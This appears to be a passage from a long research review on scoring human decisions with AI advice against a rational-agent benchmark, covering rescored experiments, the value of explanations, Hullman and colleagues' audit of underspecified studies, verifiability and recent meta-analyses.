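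The earlier estimates came from a preregistered regression that may not suit the question. Its printed formula has no term that lets the effect of seeing the AI vary with the explanation. In such a model, seeing the AI shrinks the spread of errors by the same proportion in every group, so a group with larger errors in both rounds tends to show a larger fall in error, regardless of its explanation's effect. If the actual code matches the formula, the later figures are more reliable. The benefit of ILIV-SHAP with the more complementary AI is the only advantage of the new explanation that clearly appears in both versions, and its size depends on the analysis.

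### Information that people could not have used

The two disguised features make this a favourable test. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they built in the complementarity. Participants couldn't know what Feature Y meant, so they had no opinion about it that the AI could contradict. They only had to accept that the AI could use a number they couldn't interpret.

In most of the rescored experiments, people miss information for other reasons. Participants in the deepfake study could see a flickering face but may have dismissed it as a distraction. Someone with a mistaken belief about a cue may resist an explanation that highlights it. The house-price experiment is closer to the case of a doctor who can't interpret a laboratory value that the AI uses. It provides some evidence that highlighting can help in such cases, but little about whether it would help someone who has looked at the information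 and drawn the wrong conclusion.

The highlighting may also have worked by changing how much people trusted the AI. An ideal agent gives more weight to an AI that adds more to people's answers. The features of such an AI therefore receive larger credits, and more of them should pass the threshold. If participants took highlighted rows as a sign that the AI was worth following, they would have relied less on the AI that added less. That could explain why the later version found a benefit with one AI and a loss with the other, even if no one learned which features they had overlooked.

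A group with randomly highlighted features would have helped separate these possibilities, as the random heatmap did for the hotel reviews. The new explanation sorted the table, highlighted some rows and added a sentence about complementary information, and the experiment also can't show which of these changes mattered.

### Pointing out what the AI missed

A newer method, *ComplLLM* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), avoids judging every feature through a single prediction. It trains a language model to read a text and list findings that add to an existing recommendation. In the paper's medical example, the recommendation is a vision model's estimate of heart disease risk from an X-ray, and the text is a radiologist's report. A finding might be an enlarged outline of the heart.

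The researchers use a language model, Qwen3-8B, to list the findings in the reports. They then estimate how the findings change the probability of disease once the risk estimate is known. A finding that the risk estimate already reflects has no value here, however important it is medically. The researchers train the model on examples of valuable findings, then reward it in a second stage for choosing findings that raise a rational agent's score. It gets no reward for a finding that isn't in the report, which discourages it from inventing evidence.

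In the medical example, this method looks for information the *AI* missed. In another of the paper's tasks, it looks for points in human reviews of scientific papers that an AI-written review left out. This could help with the main problem on the LSAT questions, where people lost most by following the AI when it was wrong. A doctor who learns that the report contains a worrying finding the AI's estimate doesn't reflect has a specific reason to doubt that estimate.

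The evidence so far is indirect, because neither of the two checks measures whether people make better decisions. For the medical task, a cardiologist and an internist commented on the relevance of the findings. For the paper reviews, the added points made another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, more accurate at judging whether a paper had been accepted.

### A model audit without people

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also applied their framework to auditing AI models. They trained one small language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test case, they picked one of the two at random and gave it a text to continue. The decision-maker saw the text and the continuation and had to judge whether the model was toxic. An answer counted as correct if it matched the model's training data.

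The explanations came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, called features. Researchers try to match these features to recognisable kinds of content. The decision-maker saw verbal descriptions of one to five of the most important features.

For a rational agent, the value of the explanation levelled off at three features, which alone provided about 96% of the theoretical value of explanation. The actual decision-maker gained nothing from one or two features, but its accuracy rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five (95% interval 0.03 to 0.05). The fourth and fifth features hardly added information for the rational agent, so they must have helped the decision-maker use information that the first three already contained. Perhaps a further description made a pattern easier to recognise, or outweighed a misleading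 one.

That decision-maker was another language model, Qwen3-14B, and no people took part. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest that training could help a decision-maker use more of the available information, which is plausible because the rational agent knows how often each pattern goes with each model, while Qwen received no solved examples. Qwen was also scored on a slightly different question from the one it was answering. A model trained on clean comments might continue an offensive text offensively, and Qwen could reasonably call it toxic and still be marked wrong.

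The comparison with no explanation is also flawed because Qwen was told to act as a security analyst only when it saw the features. This can't account for the rise from one feature to five, since those conditions shared the same instructions. But Qwen also wrote the feature descriptions, and may have found them easier to interpret than a person would. A human auditor might find five descriptions harder to take in than two.

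## Which published studies can be scored this way

Like Qwen in the model audit, people in experiments on AI advice often know far less than the rational agent they are compared with. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can't call people's decisions biased unless those people had enough information to work out the best decision. Of the 39 studies they checked, only 10 (26%) met this standard in at least one condition.

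### Ten studies out of 39

Hullman and colleagues randomly sampled 46 papers from an existing survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, most published between 2018 and 2021. Seven studied questions with no right answer, such as whether a decision seemed fair. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, for instance that people relied on the AI too much.

| Could participants have worked out the best decision? | Studies | Share |
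|---|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 | 18% |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 | 8% |
| The paper gives too little detail to tell | 4 | 10% |
| No | 25 | 64% |

At best, if the four unclear studies count as passes, 64% of the audited studies fail. The audit's text gives the figure as over 70% "at best", but that counts the unclear studies as failures.

The 26% is also uncertain. Two of the researchers divided the papers between them and discussed only the difficult ones, so most papers had a single coder. The standard itself leaves room for judgement, because participants need "ample" information about how signals relate to outcomes, and the audit doesn't specify how many solved examples are enough to stand in for the exact probabilities. When Jessica Hullman announced a first draft in January 2024, the count was 6 of 35. With only 39 studies, sampling error alone would allow a true share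 from about 15% to 41%, and most studies would fail even at the top of that range.

The standard is lenient about flat payment. A study that pays everyone the same amount passes the test for scoring, because participants know exactly what each answer will earn. But since every answer earns the same, a rational participant has no reason to read the case. Two of the ten passing studies paid this way.

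Only 7 of the 39 studies judged answers by the same rule they used to pay participants. This matters because a good answer under one rule can be a poor one under another. The study by Bansal and colleagues meets the information requirement but fails this one because it paid bonuses for high accuracy on the reviews. Participants who always copied the AI would get exactly 42 of 50 answers right, too few for a bonus. Participants who expected to get 41.5 right by judging alone, with independent errors, would earn slightly more on average because they would sometimes get the bonus. Measured by accuracy, however, judging alone would be a small loss.

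### What participants need to know

To find the best decision, a participant needs to know:

- which outcomes are possible and which answers are allowed
- how common each outcome is
- how the things on the screen, including the AI's prediction, relate to the outcome
- how the researchers will score each answer

Participants don't need the second item if the screen shows the probability of the outcome directly, but they have to know that this is what the number means. Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. The AI shows its "confidence", which is the probability that its prediction is right given the flight's features. They object that this probability should also take the prediction into account, although this changes nothing for an ordinary model, whose prediction follows from the features.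 Their sounder objection is that participants can't tell from the word "confidence" which probability they are looking at.

Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, which the audit codes as passing in some conditions, shows what happens when an item is missing. Only one of the groups that saw the classifier's label also learned its true accuracy of 87%. A participant in the label-only group who guesses that the classifier is right 60% of the time and that she is right 70% of the time should overrule it whenever they disagree. If she is as accurate as the average unaided participant, she will score 51%, 36 points less than if she had copied the label. A researcher would diagnose under-reliance, but all her choices were correct given her wrong guesses about two accuracy rates that she was never told.

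Stating the accuracy closed about half of the gap between the label-only group and the classifier, but some of that gain may not come from the information, since even a false figure of 50% helped. Without the extra group, readers could easily have blamed the whole 25-point gap on how people use AI.

Hullman and colleagues' four sources of loss make sense only once participants have the four items. In the re-arrest experiment, prior loss would come from forgetting the 42% base rate, receiver loss from misreading the criminal record, updating loss from giving the AI's estimate too little weight, and optimisation loss from settling on a risk of 30% and then answering "yes". Testing for any of these errors also tests whether participants understood the task.

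### Computing a ceiling and calling the gap an error

A researcher can compute a rational benchmark years after an experiment, whatever its instructions said, if the data on cases, AI outputs, answers and outcomes survive. This applies to the 25 studies that fail the audit too. They can also still show cause and effect. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised study with no stated base rate or scoring rule can establish that an AI made people more accurate. Such a study can't establish that the people without the AI decided badly.

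Participants fall short of the ceiling partly because of things they had no way of knowing and partly because they made poor use of what they did know. Only the second is a human error. A designer may see both as room for improvement, but the remedies differ. A sentence of instructions might fix the first, while the second may need a new interface or training.

The audit's sample includes the hotel-review and LSAT experiments, but not the re-arrest and deepfake experiments. The same test can be applied to all four.

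| What participants had to go on | Hotel reviews | LSAT | Re-arrest | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How common each outcome is | No report that they knew | One correct option in four | 42% re-arrested | Half fake |
| How the case relates to the truth | Three practice reviews | Logic settles the answer | 14 practice cases with outcomes | Their own eyes and some examples of distractions |
| How far to trust the AI | 87% accuracy, in one group | Rescaled confidence, plus feedback | Explanation and plot of how its estimates matched outcomes | A percentage for each video |
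| How answers score | Two cents per correct answer | Pay per correct answer, plus bonuses | Both rules, with a worked example | Not the rule used in the reanalyses |

### Where the shortfall counts as an error

The re-arrest experiment comes closest to meeting the standard. Fogliato and colleagues told participants that the AI had all the information they had and more, and that it was the most accurate of many models. They also explained that about 60% of the people to whom it gave a 60% risk were re-arrested. A careful participant could work out from this that the best strategy was to adopt the AI's percentage and answer "yes" whenever it was above 50%. That strategy would have been right about 66% of the time, compared with 57.6% for participants. This gap of nearly nine points can fairly be called an error. The remaining gap between the strategy's accuracy and the overfitted ceiling in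 Guo and colleagues' main reanalysis doesn't count, because nobody could have closed it.

Even the nine points may not be due to biased reasoning. The instructions correctly warned that a tool could match outcomes in this way and still predict poorly, since one that gave everybody a 42% risk would pass the same test. This warning may have discouraged some people from relying on the AI. They also had little financial reason to find out how well it predicted, because copying it on the 12 yes/no cases that counted would earn only about 20 cents more than answering "no" every time. Half of all assessments took ten seconds or less.

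The LSAT experiment passes less clearly than the audit's single code for the whole study suggests. Bansal and colleagues explained the pay and the confidence score to participants, but the rescaled score overstated the AI's chance of being right whenever a third option was plausible. Feedback after each question could correct this only slowly. After ten questions, an estimate of the AI's accuracy would typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and participants would have seen only three or four of its mistakes.

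The rational agent in effect had the answer key to the LSAT questions, but a perfect reasoner could answer them without it, so the shortfall still comes from people's reasoning. It reflects the difficulty of the questions at least as much as any bias towards the AI.

In the hotel review task, participants who knew the classifier was 87% accurate still scored 12 points below it. Anyone who didn't expect to beat 87% alone would have done best to copy it, and only about 18% of Lai and Tan's participants overestimated their own score in the exit survey, so this gap looks like a real error. The other four groups that Guo and colleagues rescored didn't know the classifier's accuracy. By the standard of the audit, which Hullman and Hartline also co-wrote, those groups' losses are therefore not evidence of bias.

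Reaching the ceiling in the 2026 reanalysis of the same reviews requires even more knowledge. The classifier learned how wording relates to deception from 1,280 labelled reviews, while participants had three, so their distance from that ceiling reflects missing training more than poor judgement.

The deepfake experiment is the hardest to judge. Participants knew that half the videos were fake, and Berger and colleagues describe the middle of the slider as meaning "just as likely a deepfake as not a deepfake". But participants also needed to know how far to trust the AI's percentages, and its accuracy on the full set of contest videos would have misled them. It was 65% accurate on that set, which made it look no better than Groh and colleagues' paid recruits working alone, but 80% accurate in the experiment. Someone who knew only the 65% figure would have had good reason to keep their own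 answer, and the reanalysis would have counted this as unused information.

Hullman and colleagues found that, among studies that gave participants enough information but made errors in it, the most common error was to state a model's accuracy on one set of cases and then show participants cases on which it did better or worse. The four-task advice experiment has the same fault, since participants were told that the advice was 80% accurate, but the census advice was right only 73% of the time.

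The mismatch can mislead researchers too. Groh and colleagues' participants scored 73% with AI help on a set of 50 videos, and the AI alone scored 80% on the same set. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), a study of how people spot deepfakes on social networks, instead compares the 73% with the AI's 65% on a different set of videos, and concludes that people and machines do best together.

Participants in the deepfake experiment also didn't know about the quadratic score, but this doesn't undermine the estimates of how much information their answers contained, because the rational agent corrects for how they used the slider. However, those estimates don't show that participants made poor use of what they knew.

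### People in real jobs don't know the probabilities either

A website moderator doesn't know what share of reviews is fake, and a doctor may not know how often a program is right about patients like the one in the room. An experiment that gives participants these numbers gives them information that hardly anyone has at work. The numbers can also change how people behave. In *Diverse Misinformation*, participants who were not looking for deepfakes classified videos correctly 51% of the time, compared with 66% for Groh and colleagues' participants, who knew what they were looking for. The two studies used different people and procedures, so the warning may not account for the whole 15-point difference. Still, someone who knows that half the videos are fake is surely more suspicious than someone scrolling through a news feed. A study that meets the audit's standard could therefore misrepresent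 how people perform in ordinary life.

In the same January 2024 post, Jessica Hullman replies with the example of predicting re-arrest. Participants who aren't told the base rate don't have a judge's experience to draw on, so they each make a different guess, and the researcher can't tell a bad guess from bad reasoning. There is no reason to think that this mix of guesses resembles what happens in a courtroom. The 2025 paper adds that people's motives differ as well. A traveller who has to arrive on time studies a flight's record closely, and an experiment can't easily reproduce that motive. Hullman and colleagues also see an ethical problem in grading participants on whether their private guesses happen to match the researcher's data.

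They don't ask every study to meet the standard. Researchers who want to learn how people fill such gaps can leave the gaps open, as long as they describe the resulting decisions without grading them. Participants also don't have to forget what they already know, because researchers can collect each person's own answer first and treat it as one of the signals, as the 2024 reliance framework does.

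This reply is convincing about the word "bias", but it is less useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a program whose accuracy on its own patients nobody knows. The hospital needs to learn how doctors perform without that knowledge, and a randomised trial under those conditions would be the right study. Researchers could serve both purposes by randomising the information, giving one group the base rate and the AI's accuracy on the cases at hand and withholding both from another. The difference between the groups would measure how much the missing information lowers performance, and the gap between the informed group's performance and a realistic ceiling would come closer to measuring human error.

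Many of the studies that leave the information out are also unrealistic. A moderator who works with a classifier for months can learn roughly how often it is wrong, at least if complaints and appeals reveal its mistakes. A crowd worker who has done only three practice reviews lacks that experience and isn't given the statistics either.

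## What the re-scored experiments share and where they differ

Hullman's group has rescored five published experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which cover ten tasks in total. The table omits the house-price experiment, which the group ran itself, and the model audit, which had no human participants. The AI's lead is its accuracy minus that of unaided participants, in percentage points. On the last four tasks, the "AI" was an average of other people's answers.

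| Task | Shown besides the prediction | Information in the explanations | AI's lead | How far participants fell short | Original conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap, examples or stated accuracy | 40–50% of the theoretical value; 26–39% of the human-complementary value | 36 | At least 12 points below the AI | Confirmed and extended |
| Beer reviews | Confidence, highlighted words | Almost none beyond people's answers | 2 | No figure | Confirmed |
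| Book reviews | Confidence, highlighted words | Almost none beyond people's answers, except in one format | Under 2 | No figure | Confirmed |
| LSAT questions | Confidence, written arguments | Not measured | 0 to 11 | Captured a small part of the value above the AI's score | Confirmed and extended |
| Re-arrest | No explanation | None to measure | 10 | 9 points below the AI | Confirmed in part, contradicted in part |
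| Deepfakes | No explanation | None to measure | 14 | Answers held 30% of the available value | Extended |
| Art | "Human" or "AI" label | None to measure | 11 | Captured 33% of what the advice could add | Not tested |
| Cities | "Human" or "AI" label | None to measure | 8 | Captured 37% | Not tested |
| Sarcasm | "Human" or "AI" label | None to measure | 6 | Captured 23% | Not tested |
| Census | "Human" or "AI" label | None to measure | 3 | Captured 12% | Not tested |

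Participants saw explanations on four of the ten tasks, and the group measured the information in those explanations on three. Only the hotel reviews provide evidence that explanations can contain a lot of information people lack. The beer and book reviews, both from the same experiment, provide evidence that explanations can repeat what people already know. Explanations didn't help on the fourth task, the LSAT questions, but that could be either because they repeated what people knew or because people didn't use the new information in them.

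Shortfalls were more common, appearing on eight tasks. The figures are in different units, so they can't be compared down the column, and several depend on a ceiling that may be too high because the ideal agent could memorise the cases. But on six of the eight tasks, participants also did worse than a simple rule that can be applied without looking at the case. For hotel reviews, re-arrest and deepfakes, the rule is to copy the AI. For art, cities and sarcasm, it is to give the advised answer an 80% chance of being right. This comparison doesn't depend on an estimated ceiling, although nobody could have known beforehand how well copying would work on the deepfakes.

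None of the reanalyses clearly overturned an original finding. Guo and colleagues (2024) claim to contradict one finding, about re-arrest, but their claim depends on unaided answers that half of the participants never gave.

### Why the results differ

The size of the AI's lead almost perfectly separates the tasks where participants lost to the simple rule from those where they beat it. The lead was at least 6 points on every task where they lost. They beat the rule on the beer and book reviews and the census task, where the lead was 3 points or less, and on the LSAT questions, where the lead is too uncertain to classify. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a better AI is harder to beat. People who move halfway towards the AI's answers will end up well below an AI that is far better than they are, but close to one that is about as good.

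An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues allows a fairer comparison, because it kept the AI's accuracy at 73% and changed the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe it in their meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Unaided people were right on 55% of fake hotel reviews and 81% of bird pictures. With the AI, they were right on 69% of the reviews, 4 points below the AI alone, and 90% of the bird pictures, 9 points above unaided people.

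If people and the AI made mistakes independently, someone who always knew which of them to believe would reach 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. Each figure is about 14 or 15 points above the better of the two alone, so the potential gain was about the same for both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The gain on the reviews was also harder to achieve because people were only 55% accurate, which means most of their correct answers were lucky guesses that nobody could tell apart from the wrong ones.

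The more people already work out for themselves, the less an explanation can add to their answers. On the hotel reviews, Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimate that people's answers without explanations were worth only about 0.1 more than guessing, or a fifth of the theoretical value. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's confidence were already right 89% of the time.

These conditions changed together, so two experiments can't show which of them mattered. On the hotel reviews, people judged poorly without help, the AI was far better than they were, and the explanations were informative. On the product reviews, people judged well without help, the AI was about as good as they were, and the explanations added little. Even random highlighting helped on the hotel reviews, which suggests that most of the improvement there came from the AI's advantage over people.

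A researcher could test this by repeating the hotel-review experiment with the same reviews and one-colour highlighting, but reversing enough of the classifier's labels to lower its accuracy to about 55%. A good part of the heatmap's 10-point gain should remain if people learned something about the review from the highlighted words, but almost none should remain if they were deferring to the classifier.

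### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) offer a simpler account in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their main example is an AI that reports that a maze has a way through. A person who doubts this would have to solve the maze to find out. If the AI also highlights its path, the person can trace it in seconds, accept the answer if the path works, and spend time only on the mazes where it fails. They compare this with mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. The check can be one-sided, since a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

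Highlighted words and lists of important features rarely let people check whether the AI's answer is right. They describe how the AI reached its answer, and a reader can find that description plausible even when the answer is wrong. People may take highlighting that matches their intuitions as confirmation, and they can explain away any mismatch. On this view, it also makes little difference whether the explanation describes the AI's reasoning faithfully.

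Fok and Weld support their theory with 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, including the hotel reviews, the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer, and people with the AI failed to beat both people alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and people with the AI beat both. The other three include Bansal and colleagues' product reviews and LSAT questions, where people with the AI beat both without verifiable explanations. Fok and Weld don't count these against their theory, because people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

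The pattern is striking, but it depends on Fok and Weld's own judgement of which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already public when they made it. The judgement isn't obvious from the type of explanation. Written rationales appear seven times in the list, three times as unverifiable and four times as verifiable, and only the verifiable ones worked. The theory would be easier to test if people who didn't know the results rated the explanations, or if researchers measured how quickly and accurately participants could check an answer.

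Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the theory. They argue that being verifiable is the same as being useful only when the explanation itself reveals the truth, and that explanations can also help through their statistical links with the AI's predictions and the features of the case. For example, an explanation may show that the AI is less likely than usual to be right, without showing whether it is right this time. A person who knows this can make better decisions on average without verifying any of the AI's predictions.

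The maze also fits this framework. A rational agent who sees the whole maze gains nothing from the highlighted path, but a person with ten seconds to answer gains a lot, so the path has high human-complementary value. Verification is the extreme case, in which no doubt about the answer remains. Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a spectrum, so the two positions are closer than either paper suggests.

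Among the rescored experiments, the confidence score on the beer reviews is the one good example of help without verification. People couldn't use it to confirm any single answer, but those who saw it did better than both the AI and unaided people. This counts against any claim that people need verification to outperform the AI. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that explanations must allow verification to help people do so, because a confidence score gives no reasons and adding highlighting brought no further improvement.

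In the hotel review experiment, unverifiable heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 points. This does not contradict Fok and Weld's argument, because the two papers define "help" differently. Guo, Ustun and Hullman count any rise in people's score, while Fok and Weld ask whether people with the AI beat the AI alone. With the heatmap, people still scored 14.5 points below the AI. Fok and Weld had also warned that when the AI is much better than its users, explanations may raise scores only by persuading people to trust it blindly, and the trust figures from this experiment support that.

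Guo, Ustun and Hullman have the better theoretical argument, because partial evidence about an answer can be useful. But the rescored experiments support Fok and Weld in practice. No explanation of the AI's reasoning demonstrably helped people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, except possibly the highlighted features in the house-price experiment, which produced a small gain.

Both groups agree on how to judge reliance. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following the advice was a good bet. Guo and colleagues (2024) describe this as the closest work to their own and present their framework as a way to calculate strategy-graded reliance.

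### What the meta-analyses add

The 2024 meta-analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, not 370 studies as Guo, Ustun and Hullman state. An experiment with several conditions contributes several effect sizes, so there were far fewer than 370 separate tests.

In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), people with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone. The combination scored 0.46 above the human alone when the human was the better of the two, and 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better. This agrees with the pattern in the ten tasks and is partly independent of it, because the meta-analysis covers papers published from January 2020 to June 2023, and Lai and Tan's appeared earlier.

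In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. They therefore suggest that researchers give these topics less attention and study how to divide work between people and AI instead. The rational-agent account gives a reason to hesitate, because an average near zero could combine tasks where explanations had nothing to add with tasks where they helped. The results did vary far more between experiments than chance would explain. The meta-analysis also compares experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and these differ in many other ways. But showing that there are real benefits behind the near-zero average requires finding tasks where explanations help for the right reason, and the hotel reviews are a poor candidate.

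The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published a much larger synthesis in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. They used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, and on those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

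This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002), but the paper reports no such link for beating the better of the person and the AI. Explanations would produce larger gains over people alone if they persuaded people to follow an AI that is better than they are, as they seem to have done with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) treat the link as exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other respects. An explanation from a generative model may also contain facts or arguments that are new to its user, unlike a heatmap of text the user already has. None of the five rescored experiments used generative AI, so they all fall outside this synthesis.

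*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis to see whether participants found out if their answers were right. When participants got this feedback, explanations were associated with better results than the human or the AI achieved alone. Without it, explanations were associated with worse results. This evidence is only correlational, so the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

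People may need feedback to outperform the AI, because without it they can't learn which highlighted words tend to accompany a wrong prediction. The rescored experiments are consistent with this but don't establish it. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their participants outperformed the AI, whereas Lai and Tan gave feedback only on three practice reviews. But Bansal and colleagues' participants did just as well with feedback and no explanation, and on most tasks the AI was no better than they were working alone.

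### How much five experiments can show

The group chose its cases to demonstrate a method. Guo and colleagues (2024) describe their three as well-regarded experiments, and the 2025 and 2026 papers also present their reanalyses as demonstrations. Cases chosen this way are reasonable for introducing a method, but they can't show how often explanations in general lack new information. Even if the hotel, beer and book reviews were a random sample, two tasks out of three would be compatible with a true share from 9% to 99%.

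Guo and Hullman are co-authors on every reanalysis, so the papers aren't independent checks on one another. If their shared method overestimates the best achievable score on small sets of cases, for example, people would seem to fall short in every reanalysis. The group has published code for its analyses, so outside researchers can check them.

Two other teams have studied some of the same data with different methods, but neither calculated the value of an explanation. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez explained the results on the four advice tasks by how well the advice fitted people's own confidence. Berger and colleagues included the re-arrest answers in their comparison of ten datasets.

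A method from a separate group can be applied to the hotel reviews with nothing more than published figures. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They illustrate this only with hypothetical data. On a task with two possible answers, if the AI's accuracy is q and people agree with it on a share f of cases, the highest accuracy they can reach is:

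1 − |q − f|

If an AI has accuracy q and people agree with it on a fraction f of cases, with f between 1 − q and q, their lowest possible accuracy is q + f − 1. To be more accurate than the AI, they have to agree with it on more than a fraction 2q − 1 of cases.

Lai and Tan's classifier was right on 87% of reviews (q = 0.87), so people had to agree with it on more than 74% of reviews to have any chance of being more accurate than it was. Those who saw the random heatmap agreed on 73.4%, so they could have reached at most 86.4% accuracy, even if they had overruled the classifier on the best possible reviews. Those who saw the real heatmap agreed on 78.7%, which allows any accuracy from 65.7% to 91.7%. They scored 72.5%, little better than if they had agreed equally often whether the classifier was right or wrong.

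These figures support the 2024 reanalysis's findings that participants followed the classifier too rarely and chose poorly when to overrule it. The calculation also avoids a weakness of the group's own method, because it doesn't depend on what each person would have answered alone. However, its upper limit on performance is less realistic, because it assumes that someone could recognise every AI mistake, even when the review contains no sign of it.

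### The objection that people are not Bayesian

People often don't update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and their choices can violate decision theory. For example, someone may prefer A to B and B to C, but prefer C to A. Critics therefore ask why researchers should compare people with a perfectly rational agent.

Jessica Hullman replies in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) that this objection confuses a description of behaviour with a standard for it. The rational agent is a benchmark, and researchers want to know how far real people are from it. She adds that anyone who calls a decision good or bad already assumes some standard, and that decision theory makes the standard explicit. If nobody can define a right answer, researchers should not grade the decisions by any method. If they disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, they can repeat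 the analysis with several scoring rules.

For the ceiling itself, the reply is convincing, because the ceiling holds however people reason, as Guo and colleagues (2025) also point out.

The objection is stronger when researchers use the benchmark to explain what people did. A large gap doesn't show whether people missed a cue, noticed it and distrusted it, or understood it and answered carelessly. In the deepfake experiment, the group concluded from the unused information that people had simply relied on the AI, although participants didn't move the slider in three-quarters of trials. Explaining a gap requires further evidence or a model of how people actually reason.

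Some recent models include imperfect reasoning of this kind. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amin, Bennouna and colleagues show that people who overlook the overlap between their own information and the AI's count the shared evidence twice, and may decide worse with informative advice than without it. In *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), Chen, Lin and Huang reach a similar result through a different mechanism, in which advice leads even a perfect Bayesian to stop gathering costly information that would have improved the decision.
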